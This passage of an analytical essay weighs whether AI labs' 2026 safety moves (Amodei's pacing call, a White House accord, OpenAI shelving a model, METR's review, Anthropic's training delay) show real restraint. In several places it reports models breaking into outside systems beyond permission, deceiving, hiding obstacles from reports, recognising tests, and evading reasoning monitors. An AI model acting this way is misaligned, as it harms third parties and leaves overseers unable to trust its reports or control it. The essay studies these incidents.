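On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

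He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition between them makes coordination legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

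Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and by late November Amodei could write that it had begun working with such evaluators.

Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed with the call. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace. The Business Times (2026) cautioned in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits. Cheng (2026) pointed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* to other forces still pushing toward acceleration.

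An endorsement of joint restraint doesn't commit any lab to slow down first, but it might persuade each lab that the others would slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is sometimes enough for profit-maximising labs to slow down. The endorsements could therefore have some value even if every company made them out of self-interest, though they don't show that any of the companies is safety-motivated.

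Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry a few days before the essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Another critic, President Trump, instead blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, telling investors that its potential market was $30 trillion. A leader in that position has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, because a limit on the rate of progress makes it harder for others to catch up. Established firms can also bear heavy compliance costs more easily. Amodei acknowledges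 that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

The essay gives this suspicion some support. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Slowing every lab equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, whereas a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has to give up its lead. An equal slowdown might be the only plan the leader's investors would accept, and it could still make everyone safer.

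Giving evaluators access is better evidence of concern for safety, because Anthropic did so before any rival had to. The access slows development only slightly, but it lets outsiders see and report failures that a company could otherwise keep secret. A profit-maximising lab might accept this scrutiny if customers or regulators valued the reassurance enough.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should set up:

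- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

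The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord's four layers address safety, but none of them limits how fast a lab may develop AI.

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

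Every signatory took on the same duties, so none gave up an advantage over another, and three had strong reasons to sign anyway. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as Mascellino notes. After such incidents, a profit-maximising company would welcome a voluntary agreement, especially if the alternative might be a law. The accord could still reduce risk if the auditors are independent and the companies act on their findings. The third layer is closest to Amodei's first step, but an annual audit could satisfy it, whereas his evaluators would work alongside the staff.

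### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI made its most visible sacrifice at about the same time. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

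OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company reported that on most alignment tests the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The good scores are harder to trust because OpenAI also found that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

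The company lost some weeks of sales from a new product and says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It is less clear whether this also slowed its development of new models. A lab can keep developing its next model while withholding another, and OpenAI was selling a successor within about two months of the report.

An ordinary software company would also hesitate to sell an agent that deceived its users and exceeded its instructions, particularly just after its agents had attacked other firms. Whatever the motive, the decision shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release. But on 29 September the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

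That day Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. A delay could protect the company from shareholders who want faster growth. It is a smaller sacrifice than it may appear, since OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars privately. Anthropic, by contrast, listed its shares in November, after warning prospective investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is unusually frank, though securities law gives any company a reason to disclose serious risks before it sells shares.

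### An outside check on Anthropic

In a risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR published its review of that conclusion on 20 October. The review is valuable because the labs' accounts of their own safety are hard to verify.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

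A lab with no concern for safety would have posed a similarly low risk if its models had been equally limited. The finding is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's precautions kept the risk low, and limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve. METR judged whether the evidence was adequate and did not rank the companies, so Anthropic may still be more careful than its rivals.

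Publishing the report and letting METR see the withheld material did some damage to Anthropic's reputation but barely slowed its work. If the review leads Anthropic to strengthen its monitoring before training a more capable model, the benefit could be much larger than these drawbacks.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. This is the act that comes closest to restraint as the race models define it. He wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

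Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new advanced models but kept its current models available, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

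Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If it trained such a model every three months, its capability researchers would be without the newest one about 15 percent of the time. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

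These measures weaken the company's competitive position. Amodei points out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of that size. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum where StanislavKrym posted the passage, argued that the transfer of researchers made this much more than a delay.

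But the six-week delay is short by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of that. A training run that starts six weeks late may also finish less than six weeks late. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the lab has about 17 percent more after six weeks and can make up some of the lost time.

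Gan's baseline can illustrate the delay's possible effects. By Gan's equations, if one of three evenly matched labs finishes the race six weeks later than planned and its rivals don't respond, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 31 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 74 percent. For the lab, these effects almost exactly cancel, because it had already chosen the pace that maximised its profit, and a small change from that pace reduces its profit very little.

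A six-week delay is therefore weak evidence that a lab cares about more than profit. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and better alignment makes its products easier to sell. But the delay fits Amodei's account equally well, since a safety-motivated lab would also begin with a delay its business could withstand. The timing is also ambiguous, because the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when it could have alarmed new investors or reassured cautious customers.

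Rivals have had little time to respond. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day, but that is not the same as delaying a training run. If OpenAI or Google also delayed one, that would be the first good evidence that restraint by one lab leads to restraint by others. If they used the six weeks to win Anthropic's customers, the episode would look more like the displacement in the output market.

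Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the training again if necessary. If a rival released a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still waited because its own standard wasn't met, profit would be a much less convincing explanation for the delay.
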